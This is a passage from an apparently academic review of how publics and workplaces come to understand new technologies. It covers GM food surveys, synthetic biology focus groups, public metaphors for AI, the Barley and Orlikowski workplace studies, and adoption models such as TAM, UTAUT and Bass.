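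In the next step, divergence, many images of the technology circulate at once. Few people have direct experience of it, so they depend on the media, which may sensationalize or distort it. If nobody offers them a better account, they may mistake the distortion for knowledge.

Convergence follows when a few images come to dominate. In the European debate over GM food, people in different countries settled on a contrast between the natural and the unnatural. They described the food as artificial, polluted or monstrous, and told stories about the Sorcerer's Apprentice and scientists who play God. By the last step, normalisation, the public understands at least some of the technology's real features and no longer finds the subject alarming. This resembles closure in SCOT, except that the public's image of the technology settles, and its design need not change.

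*Collective symbolic coping with disease threat and othering* applied the same four steps to media coverage of avian influenza, so the model can be applied beyond technology. That breadth is useful, but it also makes circular arguments easy. A researcher who sees many images in the newspapers can call the period "divergence" and then cite divergence to explain why there are many images. Testing the model requires separate evidence of when a country's controversy began.

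### The test on genetic engineering

A project called *Biotechnology and the European Public* supplied that kind of evidence for eighteen countries. Some researchers followed policy and legislation, while national teams analysed press coverage from 1973 to 1996. The Italian team, for example, read 340 articles from the *Corriere della Sera*. In the autumn of 1996 a Eurobarometer survey, part of the European Union's regular opinion polling, measured what representative samples knew and thought about biotechnology. Another survey followed in 1999. Researchers could therefore date a controversy from laws and newspapers, then look in the survey answers for the effects that the theory predicts.

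The survey asked people to judge statements true or false. Some tested textbook knowledge, such as whether there are bacteria that live on waste water. Others expressed what Wagner, Kronberger and Seifert call image-beliefs, all of which were false. These were that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while genetically modified ones do, that GM animals are always bigger than ordinary ones, and that eating GM fruit might modify a person's own genes. Each belief makes an abstract process concrete, picturing genes as a foreign substance that engineers put into food, the altered animal as a monster, and the alteration as an infection.

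*Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* reports that only 36 per cent of Europeans correctly called the tomato statement false in 1996, and 41 per cent in 2005. The rest include everyone who answered "don't know", so these figures don't show that most Europeans believed the statement.

Those "don't know" answers were central to the test, which compared Austria and Greece. In April 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians, over a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering. The argument reached the Greek public later, so the 1996 survey came when the two countries were at different stages. The theory predicts that image-beliefs will help explain people's opinions while a country is coping, and that they will matter less before the subject arrives and after it becomes routine. It also predicts that images will stand in for knowledge, so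 that as a public copes, fewer people should say that they don't know, even if many have picked up false images instead of biology. Wagner, Kronberger and Seifert found that "don't know" answers did fall in this way.

The comparison is better evidence than a history of a single controversy, because the two countries differed in timing and the researchers knew the timing independently of the survey answers. It still involves only two countries and two surveys, each with different respondents. It also cannot separate what people learned by talking to each other from what they read in the newspaper, so it supports the idea that publics use images to cope more firmly than the idea that they do so *together*.

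Surveys give little support to the common belief that people oppose a technology because they don't understand it. People who knew more about biotechnology were no more optimistic about it in any of the fifteen countries polled in 1996, although people with extreme views, for or against, tended to know more. A later meta-analysis found a small positive link between knowledge of science and a favourable attitude to science in general, but the link was weaker or absent for particular applications such as GM food.

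Europeans opposed some uses of gene technology and supported others. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) reported that in the 1999 survey they had become more opposed to GM food but still supported medical uses of biotechnology. They also supported cloning human cells and tissues but not cloning animals. An image of genes as contaminants would produce this pattern only if people applied it to food but not to medicine. A simpler explanation is that people could see what they would gain from a new drug but gained little from a modified tomato. The image and the benefits may both have influenced opinion, but the surveys do not show how much each contributed.

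The model also describes the early part of a controversy better than the later part. Research on Italian conversations and press articles about GM food found that, after living with the subject for some years, people had moved from a single image to a connected set of arguments about how the technology worked, who profited from it and whether citizens had any say.

### Why a false image can work in conversation

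Suppose a woman in Vienna in 1997 is having dinner with friends, and one of them asks whether she will sign the petition. She could say she has no idea what genetic engineering is, but then the conversation would move on without her. If she says she doesn't want genes in her tomatoes, her friends can agree with her, tease her or ask what she thinks of insulin made by modified bacteria. Her remark is wrong as biology, but they understand from it that she thinks someone has put something in her food that doesn't belong there, and they can discuss that objection without knowing what a gene is.

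Wagner, Kronberger and Seifert say that everyday images are functionally equivalent to scientific knowledge. This holds for what people do with an opinion in company, such as making themselves understood, taking a side and showing where they belong. It doesn't hold when someone acts on the literal content. The woman could never find a tomato without genes, because all tomatoes contain them. So the theory fits the moderate version of the claim about understanding, in which people learn what a thing is from others and can get it wrong. It doesn't support the strong version, since the survey researchers could count the belief in gene-free tomatoes as an error only by comparing it with what tomatoes contain.

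### What groups did with synthetic biology

The surveys could not show the coping process while it was happening. Kronberger, Holtz and Wagner (2012), in *Consequences of media information uptake and deliberation*, tried to observe it using the case of synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms. When they ran the study in 2008, almost nobody in Austria had heard of the field. They recruited eight groups, totalling 49 people, whose members already knew each other and met regularly. Four groups had interests that touched on biotechnology: students, an economic interest organisation, an environmental organisation and a religious development organisation. The other four did not: a human rights organisation, a family organisation and two sets of rural neighbours or friends.

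At the start, no group could define synthetic biology. Each participant marked on a chart how positive and how certain their opinion was. They then read one to four newspaper articles that Austrian journalists had written for the study from scientists' press releases. They discussed the subject, marked the chart again and filled in a questionnaire. About two weeks later, the researchers telephoned them.

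The discussions are a clear case of anchoring. In the scientists' press releases, words such as "gene" and "DNA" outnumbered words such as "genetic engineering" and "cloning" by seventeen to one. In the newspaper articles the ratio was two to one, and in the discussions it was one to three. Every group treated synthetic biology as a branch of biotechnology and talked about designer babies, cloned animals and people, GM food and the genetic enhancement of humans, none of which the articles had mentioned. Some experts had hoped that the public would compare synthetic biology with nanotechnology, which had a better reputation in Europe, but nanotechnology came up only twice.

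Participants became more certain of their opinions. On a scale from 0 (certain) to 200 (uncertain), the average fell from 150 to 98 in groups without a special interest, from 143 to 60 in the two groups that Kronberger and colleagues expected to be critical, and from 125 to 63 in the two that they expected to be supportive. Overall, opinions became neither more nor less favourable, because groups moved in opposite directions. The table gives each group's average opinion of synthetic biology on a scale from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive), along with members' views of biotechnology.

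| Group | Said biotechnology will improve life / make it worse | Opinion of synthetic biology before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 67% / 0% | −2 | 48 |
| Economic interest organisation | 17% / 50% | 18 | 42 |
| Environmental organisation | 0% / 100% | −2 | −85 |
| Religious development organisation | 0% / 75% | −22 | −61 |
| Human rights organisation | 0% / 0% | −6 | −3 |
| Family organisation | 14% / 0% | −5 | 3 |
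| Older rural neighbours | 33% / 33% | 12 | 23 |
| Younger rural friends | 25% / 25% | −6 | 1 |

Before the discussion, no group's average differed reliably from neutral. Afterwards, all four groups with an interest in the subject had moved away from neutral, but three of the other four had not. Members' private questionnaire answers followed the same pattern, so they were not simply agreeing in public. Of the 35 people reached two weeks later, everyone from the critical groups was still pessimistic, and 89 per cent of those from the supportive groups were optimistic.

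The groups largely agreed on the facts but differed over what mattered. All of them took from the articles that synthetic biology might help in medicine and energy, and that it carried risks such as bioterrorism and contamination. The students and the economic group called the articles neutral but complained of scaremongering, and they argued that progress must go on and that the law could limit the risks. The environmental group and the religious development group found the same articles euphoric. They accepted that the medical uses sounded promising but doubted that the people meant to benefit ever would. They argued that rich countries would have defeated malaria long ago if they had really wanted to.

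Kronberger and colleagues conclude that a group's values and stakes determine which parts of the information its members take up and how they judge them. This helps specify the claim by Buschmeier and colleagues that group membership decides which features of a technology matter to a person at all. In the study by Kronberger and colleagues, membership had little effect on which features people could name but a large effect on which ones they treated as decisive.

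The table suggests that people do not simply transfer their opinion of the anchor to the new technology. Half of the economic group said that biotechnology would make life worse, yet the group became more favourable to synthetic biology. Its conviction that Austria must not fall behind other countries seems to have mattered more. The groups without a special interest used the vocabulary of biotechnology more heavily than most of the interested groups did, but their opinions hardly changed. People used anchoring to understand what kind of thing synthetic biology was, but their other commitments determined whether they were for or against it.

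The study has no comparison group that read the articles without discussing them, so it cannot show how much of the change came from discussion. The researchers also chose groups they expected to take sides, with only two on each side. The shift in vocabulary, which happened in all eight groups, is the result that depends least on these choices.

### Images of AI

AI is an awkward case for the theory in two respects. Films had given the public images of AI decades before most people could use it, so the subject was never simply unknown. The theory also assumes that people depend on the media for their picture of a technology. That was true of gene splicing, but it is much less true of chatbots, which anyone with a phone can try and which people use for their homework.

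A study of German pupils aged 10 to 20 illustrates both points. *Free word association analysis of students' perception of artificial intelligence* (2025) asked 836 of them for three things they associated with the term "artificial intelligence". Of these, 526 answered between September 2021 and January 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 310 in May and June 2023. Overall, they named 355 different terms, most often "robot", then "computer", then "ChatGPT". After the release, pupils mentioned ChatGPT and other assistants, such as Siri and Snapchat's AI, much more often, and their associations moved from abstract ideas about the future toward things they could use.

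This looks like objectification, since an abstract idea has taken a concrete form. But the pupils did not need to construct that form in conversation, because a company had released it as a product. The second group also consisted of different, younger pupils, with an average age of 13.9 compared with 15.6 in the first, so age may account for some of the change.

The largest body of evidence comes from the United States. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked roughly a thousand Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like", over twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. They removed answers that participants had probably got from a chatbot, which left 11,790 metaphors. They grouped these by similarity of meaning with clustering software, then merged the clusters by hand into twenty common metaphors. The most frequent were a tool (10 per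 cent), a brain (10 per cent), a search engine (9 per cent), an assistant (8 per cent) and a robot (8 per cent). Others included a library, a genie, a child, a distorted mirror and a god. Only 57 people, 0.5 per cent, called AI a thief.

Cheng and colleagues measured how human AI seemed to people by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a given metaphor better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so "teacher" counts as a human-like metaphor. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent over the period. Warmth, measured by how close a metaphor was in meaning to words for friendliness and kindness, rose by 41 per cent, while competence fell by 8 per cent. People compared AI more often to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine.

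These data fit divergence well. The three most frequent metaphors account for only about 29 per cent of the answers, and it takes six to reach half. There is also a hint of convergence, since the general type of image shifted toward a helpful person. But a public that had converged would mostly give the same few answers, as Europeans came to do with "unnatural" food. Americans had not reached that point by August 2024, when the series ended. The number twenty depends partly on which clusters the researchers chose to merge.

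The same images turn up in other places. Secondary school students in *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* compared generative AI to a friend who is always there, a psychologist who analyses what they say, a brain and a wise person. Participants in six Estonian focus groups about AI and armed driverless vehicles understood AI-driven machines by comparing them with human beings. This agreement may reflect a shared public image, or it may come from the technology, since anyone might compare a program that answers in fluent sentences to a person.

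Apart from the Estonian groups, these studies questioned people one at a time, and most of them asked for a metaphor. A person who has to complete "AI is like" must anchor AI in something, whether or not she would do so in conversation. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, draws on the distinction that framing "is a form of public culture, while interpretation is private". The twelve thousand metaphors came from people who never met, so by this distinction they are private interpretations. They may well come from a common stock, but the survey does not show people exchanging them.

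*Discursively negotiating AI* (2025) comes closer to the process that Moscovici described, because it analysed what people posted to each other about chatbots in online communities. Through anchoring and objectification, these users had arrived at four representations of a chatbot: a "creative partner", a "multistable artifact" (roughly, one that can settle into several different uses), a "connective hackathon" and a "technology of power". But the users were early adopters in forums devoted to the subject, so they resemble Kronberger's interested groups more than her uninterested ones. Their posts are therefore poor evidence of which representations a wider public will take up, though they are good evidence that several are in circulation.

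Awareness, the first stage of the sequence, is beyond doubt, at least in the United States, where Cheng and colleagues report that over 90 per cent of people have heard of AI. Normalisation, the last stage, is harder to detect. The German pupils who answered "ChatGPT" or "Siri" instead of something from science fiction may have begun to treat AI as ordinary, or they may only have learned some brand names. Wagner, Kronberger and Seifert could check the European survey answers against a record of laws and press coverage, but the AI studies have no such record. They describe public views at particular moments, and researchers need the theory to put those moments in order.

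## How people at work settle what a new system is for

People can talk about a new technology with only a rough idea of it, but employees whose firm installs a new system have to deal with it, usually alongside colleagues of different rank and training. Researchers inside organisations can therefore watch people interpret a technology while they use it, and some have done so in several places that received the same product.

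### Two hospitals with the same scanner

The best-known case is Stephen Barley's *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986). Barley studied two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, as they began using identical computed tomography (CT) scanners, which use X-rays and a computer to produce images of slices of the body. Technologists operate the machines, while radiologists, who are doctors and rank above them, interpret the images. Barley shadowed both groups before CT scanning began and for nearly nine months afterwards. He sorted their exchanges into recurring patterns he called scripts, such as a doctor giving an order without a reason.

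*A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells the study phase by phase. Suburban began with one radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, plus two technologists who did not. The technologists explained what they had done and the radiologist confirmed it. He told them how he liked a scan done, and often why. By the end of the third week he was leaving more to their judgement, and they had begun to solve problems together.

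In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began taking turns in the scanning area. The technologists now knew more about the machine than the doctors did, which suited neither group. The technologists taught the doctors without appearing to. The doctors asked technologists about disease, which was supposed to be the doctors' own subject, and sometimes blamed them for equipment faults. Anxious and increasingly hostile, the doctors withdrew to their office, and the technologists made the routine decisions alone.

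Urban started with two knowledgeable doctors and eight technologists who had worked only with other kinds of imaging. The doctors gave orders without explaining them, contradicted their own orders and took over the controls. The technologists concluded that the doctors could ask for whatever they wished, so they waited to hear what to do each time. The doctors took this as a sign that the technologists weren't trying to learn, and tightened their control. After four weeks the doctors tried to break the pattern by staying out of the scanning area, but the technologists followed them to their office with questions, which the doctors answered derisively. The doctors returned to the machine two weeks later.

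Urban's pattern changed only after the department transferred the four technologists whom the doctors considered least competent and brought in radiologists who were new to CT. The new radiologists, unlike those at Suburban, readily asked for help, and radiologists and technologists began to direct each other.

Barley also tracked the share of operational decisions that doctors made, which started high in both hospitals. At Suburban it dropped once the inexperienced radiologists arrived, while at Urban the doctors kept most decisions for much longer and stayed in the room even after they had given some up.

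Urban's early weeks are the clearest example of how interaction can produce an outcome that neither side wanted. Each group acted on its view of the other, and in doing so confirmed the other's view of it. The doctors' belief that the technologists could not work alone, for example, helped to make that true. But the two groups were working out whose judgement should govern the CT scanner, and never disagreed about what it was, so the study is better evidence about authority over a technology than about its meaning in Pinch and Bijker's sense.

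The departments also started with different people, which offers a simpler explanation of why they diverged. Black and colleagues build on this by distinguishing skill in running the machine from skill in reading the scans. In their computer model, people gain skill by doing the work, so technologists whom doctors push aside learn slowly and still look incompetent. The scanner's benefits arrive soonest when doctors and technologists have roughly equal knowledge of how to operate it. The model explains why the first weeks at Suburban went well, but it isn't an independent test of Barley's observations because Black and colleagues built it from them.

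Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, re-analysed Barley's data under different statistical assumptions and challenged the conclusion that the two departments ended up differently. The challenge has some merit, because the doctors' share of decisions fell at both hospitals, as might happen if the scanner itself shifted decisions to the people who ran it. Two departments are too few to show how much of the change the machine caused. However, the sequence of exchanges that Barley recorded does not depend on the size of the final gap.

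### A consulting firm buys Lotus Notes

Everyone at the hospitals knew what the new machine did, but in 1991 the staff of a large consulting firm could not agree on what their new software did. Orlikowski and Gash (1993) studied the firm under the name "Alpha" in *Technological Frames*, which a computing journal published the following year. Alpha had more than 10,000 employees and had bought Lotus Notes, a program that combined email with shared databases in which groups could hold discussions. Between February and June 1991, they conducted 91 interviews, 59 with consultants and administrative staff and 32 with technologists. They also observed meetings and training classes, and monitored activity on the system.

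They borrowed the idea of a technological frame partly from Bijker, but they use it to mean the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that individuals hold and largely share with their group. They had earlier derived seven categories from published research, but only two appeared in the interviews. They therefore grouped what people said into themes and identified three parts of a frame: what the technology is, why the organisation acquired it, and how people use it from day to day. The technologists differed from everyone else on all three.

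| Part of the frame | Technologists | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| What Notes is | A breakthrough whose value is obvious | "Big email", perhaps a new spreadsheet, or no idea |
| Why the firm bought it | To transform how the firm shares knowledge and serves clients | To speed up existing communication, or for no good reason |
| How people use it | Easy to learn alone, and covered by existing rules on confidentiality | Hard to learn without relevant training, and a risk to confidentiality and reputation |

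Orlikowski and Gash had also expected managers to see Notes differently from the people under them, but found little difference. The chief information officer had bought the program with only the chairman's approval, so other managers encountered it only as users. Junior consultants were also learning to think like managers because they hoped to become managers.

The officer had decided within an hour of trying Notes that it was revolutionary. He reasoned that its value would grow with the number of users, so he had his staff install it everywhere as fast as possible, without pilots. To save time they kept training to a minimum, and one of them said that people were smart and would "figure out what to do".

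Some consultants knew almost nothing about Notes a few weeks before their office received it, about a year after the firm had bought it. One had read of the purchase in the *Wall Street Journal* and then heard nothing more until the researchers arrived. Others compared it to a word processor, a filing cabinet or a fax machine. One manager learned that it required a mouse, which reminded him of a video game and an unpleasant training course. These comparisons are examples of what Moscovici called anchoring, but the consultants mostly made them alone, and nobody corrected them.

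As a result, in the first months of use, consultants sent mail and transferred files, but most did not use the shared databases to exchange expertise, which was largely why the officer had bought Notes. His own staff used the databases constantly. They also judged the project a success because they counted installed copies, servers and databases, while the consultants wanted to know whether Notes had brought in clients or fees.

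Orlikowski and Gash attribute the disappointing result to the mismatch between frames. The interviews support this for the confused consultants, since a person who thinks Notes is a spreadsheet will not use it to share advice. But other consultants understood shared databases well enough and saw a problem that the technologists had dismissed. They asked who would be able to see confidential client data, whether a colleague in Wichita might rely on an outdated memo, and whether a court could demand the databases in a malpractice suit.

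### The technology that people enact

Orlikowski (1999) drew on the Alpha study again in *Technologies-in-Practice*, giving more weight to the firm's rules. Alpha expected its consultants, apart from partners, to bill nearly all their hours to clients, and most of them thought time spent learning Notes was not billable. Alpha also had an "up or out" system, in which those who were not promoted had to leave. Consultants believed that their distinctive knowledge gave them an edge over their rivals, so they saw a program for sharing it as a threat. The half-dozen managers and partners Orlikowski followed after their training spent an average of two minutes a day on Notes.

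The threatened consultants understood Notes much as its buyer did, and avoided its collaborative features for that reason. Better training would have helped someone who mistook Notes for a spreadsheet, but it might have made these consultants more determined to stay away. Orlikowski and Gash had already suggested that firms should treat mismatches caused by missing information differently from those caused by conflicting interests. Alpha had both kinds, and more talking could have resolved only the first.

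Orlikowski used the case to distinguish two meanings of "technology". One is the artefact, such as a copy of Notes on a disk. The other, which she calls the technology-in-practice, is the pattern that people produce by repeatedly using some of the artefact's features in a particular setting. She borrows a comparison from the anthropologist Jean Lave, who observed that everyone shares the same supermarket building, but some aisles might as well not exist for any one shopper. Similarly, two people with the same tax software can have different technologies-in-practice if one files a return with it and the other only prints blank forms.

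This view is known as the practice lens, a name taken from its published version, *Using Technology and Constituting Structures* (2000). It revises Orlikowski's earlier position that designers build social rules into a technology, which users then adopt or resist. She now follows the sociologist Anthony Giddens, for whom social rules exist only in what people do. Designers can build in features, such as a form that allows only certain entries, but these become rules for someone only when that person uses them. On this account, closure in Pinch and Bijker's sense applies to the artefact and its descriptions in manuals and advertisements, but people can still change how they use it whenever they sit down to work.

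Orlikowski compared six patterns of using Notes in three companies. Iris Associates was the small firm that designed the program, and "Zeta" was a software company with a department of fifty specialists who helped customers by telephone.

| Who | What they did with Notes | What favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Iris developers | Collaborated on building Notes itself | Little hierarchy and a belief in decentralised work |
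| Alpha technologists | Solved technical problems together | Technical skill, no billable hours and no "up or out" rule |
| Most of the Alpha consultants she observed | Checked their mail and did little else | Doubt, poor training, billing rules and rivalry |
| Some Alpha consultants | Sent memos and files faster than before | Gains in efficiency that did not threaten their standing |
| Zeta specialists, at first | Recorded every customer's problem and searched for past solutions | Hands-on training and credit for good records |
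| Zeta specialists, later | Browsed colleagues' open cases and offered help | Managers who accepted departures from the plan |

The Zeta specialists came closest to using Notes as Alpha's information officer had hoped. Their database grew from about 4,000 entries in December 1992 to 35,000 two years later, and they reported solving up to half of their cases by searching it. Their managers had changed the performance criteria to reward keeping and reusing good records. The specialists had previously helped colleagues only when asked, but with Notes they began reading one another's unsolved cases and volunteering suggestions, which nobody had planned.

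This comparison is strong evidence that a product does not determine its own use, especially since different patterns of use arose within Alpha itself. It is weaker evidence about the causes, because Zeta differed from Alpha in training, incentives and culture all at once, and Orlikowski cannot tell how much each contributed. Zeta had also built its own call-tracking application in Notes, so its specialists and Alpha's consultants were not using quite the same software.

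*Rethinking Artificial Intelligence*, in the Journal of Management Studies, has since applied the practice lens to AI. It rejects the usual view that AI resides in algorithms and that a firm can install it, and defines AI as a capability that arises only when people and algorithms work together in practice. By this definition, a company that buys a model and leaves it idle has no AI. That is a useful warning to managers who count licences, as Alpha's technologists counted copies of Notes. But it is a choice of definition, and it makes it awkward to ask what the same model can do when different people use it.

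### Making sense of a system nobody can see into

The practice lens describes the patterns of use that people arrive at. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, tried to explain how they first decide what is going on, a process he called sensemaking. In *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking*, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (2005) define it as people turning their circumstances into a situation that they can put into words and use as "a springboard" for action.

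Sensemaking starts when events stop matching expectations and people ask what is going on. They pick out a few cues and label them, then act on the label, which produces new cues. Suppose a scan at Suburban came out badly. A radiologist who had never worked with CT could notice the poor image and the technologist at the controls, and label the problem a technologist's mistake. If he then criticised her, she would be warier of him the next day, and he might take that as further evidence that she was at fault.

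Weick held that a story has to be plausible enough to act on, and that accuracy comes second. He liked to illustrate this with soldiers lost in the snow in the Alps. One of them found a map, which calmed the group and got them moving, and they made their way back. They later discovered that the map showed the Pyrenees. Weick got the story from a poem, so it isn't evidence for his idea. A wrong map helps only where almost any movement is better than none and people can correct their mistakes from the terrain as they go. The radiologists who blamed technologists for faults in the equipment also had a plausible story, and it helped drive the two groups apart.

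Weick calls a situation *equivocal* when several plausible readings fit it. More information can resolve ordinary uncertainty, but in an equivocal situation people can agree on the information and still disagree about what it means. Weick called new technologies equivocal for this reason. He was writing in 1990 about computer-controlled machinery, whose operators saw a display and had to imagine the process behind it.

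Machine learning leaves people with more to interpret and less in the system itself to correct them. When a program marks a shadow on a chest scan, a radiologist sees the mark but not what led to it. She may take it as a second opinion, an error, or the work of a rival. Seeing more marks won't settle the question, because she can't see what led to those either. A hospital can still compare the program's marks with later diagnoses and learn how often it is right, even if nobody knows how it works. That would tell the radiologist whether to treat a mark as an error, but not whether to treat the program as a colleague or a competitor.

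Scarbrough, Chen and Patriotta (2024), in *The AI of the Beholder*, studied how radiology professionals in England's National Health Service interpreted non-generative AI. They compared front-line clinical staff, people in hybrid roles, and people whose roles served the field as a whole. All three groups thought about AI in terms of a triangle of professional, client and technology, but they reached different conclusions. Front-line staff saw AI as disruptive, encroaching on their work and threatening their control over it. The other two groups were more positive, and saw it as a complement to their role or even a way to extend their influence.

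Scarbrough and colleagues attribute the difference to the professional identity that goes with each role, which filters what people notice. But AI may have different consequences for someone who reads scans all day than for someone who shapes policy for the profession. If so, the three groups were giving reasonable accounts of three different situations, and their disagreement is weaker evidence of how people interpret a single object. Roles would still matter, both because of what people stand to lose and because of how they see themselves.

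### Generative AI in a university office and among students

Unlike a CT scanner, which has a set purpose, a chatbot can draft a letter, write code or explain a contract, so its users have to decide what it is for. In *Making AI Functional with Workarounds*, Lee, Narayan and colleagues (2025) describe such systems as unfinished by design and study an attempt to finish one at a university.

Their method is autoethnography, in which researchers analyse their own experience, here using field notes and emails. Shang Chieh Lee, the first author, wanted staff with no technical training to be able to use Microsoft Copilot to ask questions in ordinary language about the university's staff development fund. The fund's records for a single faculty would run to more than 35,000 rows a year, too much text for the model to take in at once. Lee therefore wrote a program that summarised the records into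 short reports, which a customised Copilot could handle.

The harder dispute was over who should control the project. On an earlier project, a manager colleagues treated as an informal expert on IT tools had suggested connecting Lee's work to a centrally managed system. Lee took this as an attempt to bury the work in bureaucracy and declined. The manager later questioned Lee's job title in public, and a senior leader ruled that the initiative must cost nothing and go through central approval. Lee also had to reassure colleagues who seemed worried about their jobs. Lee saw the project as a way for ordinary staff to do more for themselves, but says the managers saw it as an IT system that belonged under their authority.

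Neither side persuaded the other. Lee took the project to academics in other faculties and to a university-wide research centre, and on one occasion a senior academic stepped in and ended a delay of several months. As at Alpha, rank and access to allies produced much of what constructionists often attribute to shared understanding.

This account comes from one participant in the dispute and doesn't include the managers' side. They may have had good reasons for caution, since Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the workaround became a "shadow system" outside the university's official controls. Some of the difficulty also didn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The records were too long for the model whatever people thought Copilot was for, and Lee had to change the data to make the idea work.

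Students have fewer managers to contend with, and the largest differences among them have other sources. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Access to Realized Affordances*, interviewed 42 undergraduates from three universities, one each in China, Japan and Mongolia. They read the interviews themselves and also used software to map which words occur together. They drew on Orlikowski's practice lens and the idea of an affordance, a use that an object's properties make possible for a given user, to ask which possible uses students manage to put into practice.

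Students in China, Japan and Mongolia all used generative AI to explore ideas, produce work and refine it. Those in China moved between domestic and foreign systems, while those in Japan mostly used global systems in Japanese. Students in Mongolia more often switched to English or another language when they found the Mongolian answers unsatisfactory. Students who can switch languages easily can use the chatbot as a tutor, while those who cannot have a less useful tool.

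Individual students mostly held the competing views themselves. They valued the help but worried about errors, privacy, dependence and the effect on their own thinking, and they kept using the systems despite these worries. Language and access to platforms seem to have shaped how students used AI more than their opinions of whether it was good for them. Some of this variation comes from the product itself, since language models tend to perform worse in languages with less training data. The Mongolian students' complaints may therefore have been accurate reports rather than a local interpretation.

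Li and colleagues interviewed students about what they did, whereas Barley listened in the scanning room as people worked out what the new system was for. The interviews can show that students' uses differ, but they provide little evidence about whether classmates influenced one another.

Chatbots may also change where this kind of conversation takes place. Perozzo, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-mediated Sensemaking*, studied members of an IT consultancy who used generative AI chatbots to make sense of more and less equivocal situations at work. A consultant unsure how to read a client's request would once have had to ask a colleague, as the technologists at Urban had to ask the radiologists. If she asks a chatbot instead, she may get a plausible interpretation sooner, but her colleagues will not hear the question and cannot tell her if they read the request differently.

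## Whether interaction causes adoption, and whether meaning is what it carries

Interviews and observation can show colleagues working out what a system is for, but not whether each person would have used it differently alone. Testing that requires comparing people who had contact with other users to similar people who did not. Most researchers who have attempted this started from theories in information systems, marketing or economics rather than constructionism, and those theories give shared meaning little or no role in explaining why people adopt a technology.

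### Usefulness, ease and the opinion of others

In 1989 the information systems researcher Fred Davis published the technology acceptance model (TAM), which explains people's use of a computer system by how far they believe it would improve their performance at work (perceived usefulness) and take little effort to use (perceived ease of use). Researchers measure both beliefs with questionnaires and check how well the answers predict use. In one of Davis's surveys, reported use correlated at 0.63 with perceived usefulness and 0.45 with perceived ease of use. He concluded that people will put up with a difficult system if it does something they need, but that ease of use cannot make up for a lack of usefulness.

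TAM leaves out the influence of other people. In 2003, Venkatesh, Morris, Davis and Davis merged it with seven other models into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). UTAUT keeps usefulness and ease of use, renamed "performance expectancy" and "effort expectancy". It adds social influence, meaning how far a person believes that people important to her think she should use the system, and facilitating conditions, such as technical support. In their data, social influence mattered where an employer made use compulsory, and mainly while the system was new.

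This idea of social influence is narrow because it covers only pressure. If two colleagues decide over lunch that a chatbot is a kind of search engine, neither has told the other to use it, and a questionnaire about what important people want would miss the conversation.

Within these limits, social pressure seems to matter less than usefulness. *Safety First* (2026), a study of employees' adoption of AI tools, reports that meta-analyses usually find a standardised coefficient of 0.30 or more for performance expectancy and 0.10 to 0.20 for social influence. (A coefficient of 0.30 means that when the belief rises by one standard deviation, the outcome rises by 0.30 standard deviations.) But performance expectancy is an opinion, and people may have formed it by talking to each other. Venkatesh and Davis allowed for this in their 2000 extension of TAM, in which the views of people important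 to a user change how useful the user thinks a system is. The coefficients therefore don't show where people's opinions of a system came from.

A measure of usefulness that doesn't rely on opinion is more informative. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) used a 2024 survey of European workers and an index of how exposed each occupation is to generative AI. The index strongly predicted whether a worker used AI, even after adjusting for skills, computer use, industry and workplace size. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that meaning decides uptake, since people whose work the technology suits are more likely to use it. It is compatible with the moderate claim, because some workers in the least exposed occupations used AI too, and occupations differ in how much their members talk about it.

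### A curve that looks like word of mouth

Diffusion models leave out individual beliefs and describe how a product spreads through a whole market. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the best-known one in 1969:

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

F(t) is the share of eventual buyers who have bought by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which that share grows. The left side is the chance that someone who has not yet bought will buy now. On the right, p is the chance that they buy regardless of what anyone else has done, and q measures how much the chance of buying rises as more people own the product. Bass called people who buy independently innovators and those influenced by earlier buyers imitators.

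Suppose that 1,000 households will eventually buy a device, and that p is 0.03 and q is 0.38, roughly the averages that Sultan, Farley and Lehmann found in a 1990 review of many products. Nobody owns the device at the start, so 3 per cent, or 30 households, buy it in the first year. In the second year the chance of buying is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.03 = 0.0414, and 40 of the remaining 970 households buy. In the third year the chance is about 0.057, and 53 buy. Sales peak in the eighth year, when 478 households already own the device, each of the others has a 21 per cent chance of buying, and 110 do. Sales then fall because fewer households are left. By the end of the eighth year 588 households own the device, compared with 216 if q were zero.

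A large q doesn't prove that most sales come from imitation, because q is estimated by fitting a curve to sales, and a market can produce the same curve without any imitation. If the price falls a little each year, and a few households are rich, most are in the middle and a few are poor, sales will start slowly, speed up and then slow down as each group becomes able to afford the product. Fitting the Bass equation to those sales would give a large q even if no household had imitated another.

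In a classic 1950s study, Coleman, Katz and Menzel found that American doctors' adoption of a new antibiotic was linked to their ties with other doctors. Van den Bulte and Lilien later argued that this apparent contagion vanishes once the analysis includes marketing effort, as Conley and Udry (2008) note in *Learning About a New Technology*.

### Why friends adopt together

Data on who knows whom are better evidence than a sales curve, but they don't settle whether interaction causes adoption. Friends may adopt a product together because they are alike, since people tend to befriend others who resemble them (homophily). They may share a setting, such as a workplace that installs the product on every desk. Or one may have influenced the other. Only this last explanation supports the claim that interaction causes adoption.

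The economist Charles Manski showed in 1993 that the difficulty can remain even with perfect data on groups. He called it the reflection problem. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors and saw a man and his reflection move together could not tell whether the image caused the man's movements or copied them. Suppose that a worker's use of a system depends on her own skill and on two facts about her group:

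use = b × (group's average use) + c × (group's average skill) + d × (own skill)

Here b is the influence of her colleagues' behaviour, and c is the help she gets from having skilled colleagues, whether or not they use the system. Averaging this equation over the group shows that the group's average use equals its average skill multiplied by (c + d) / (1 − b). Average use therefore carries no information that average skill doesn't already contain. Substituting it back gives:

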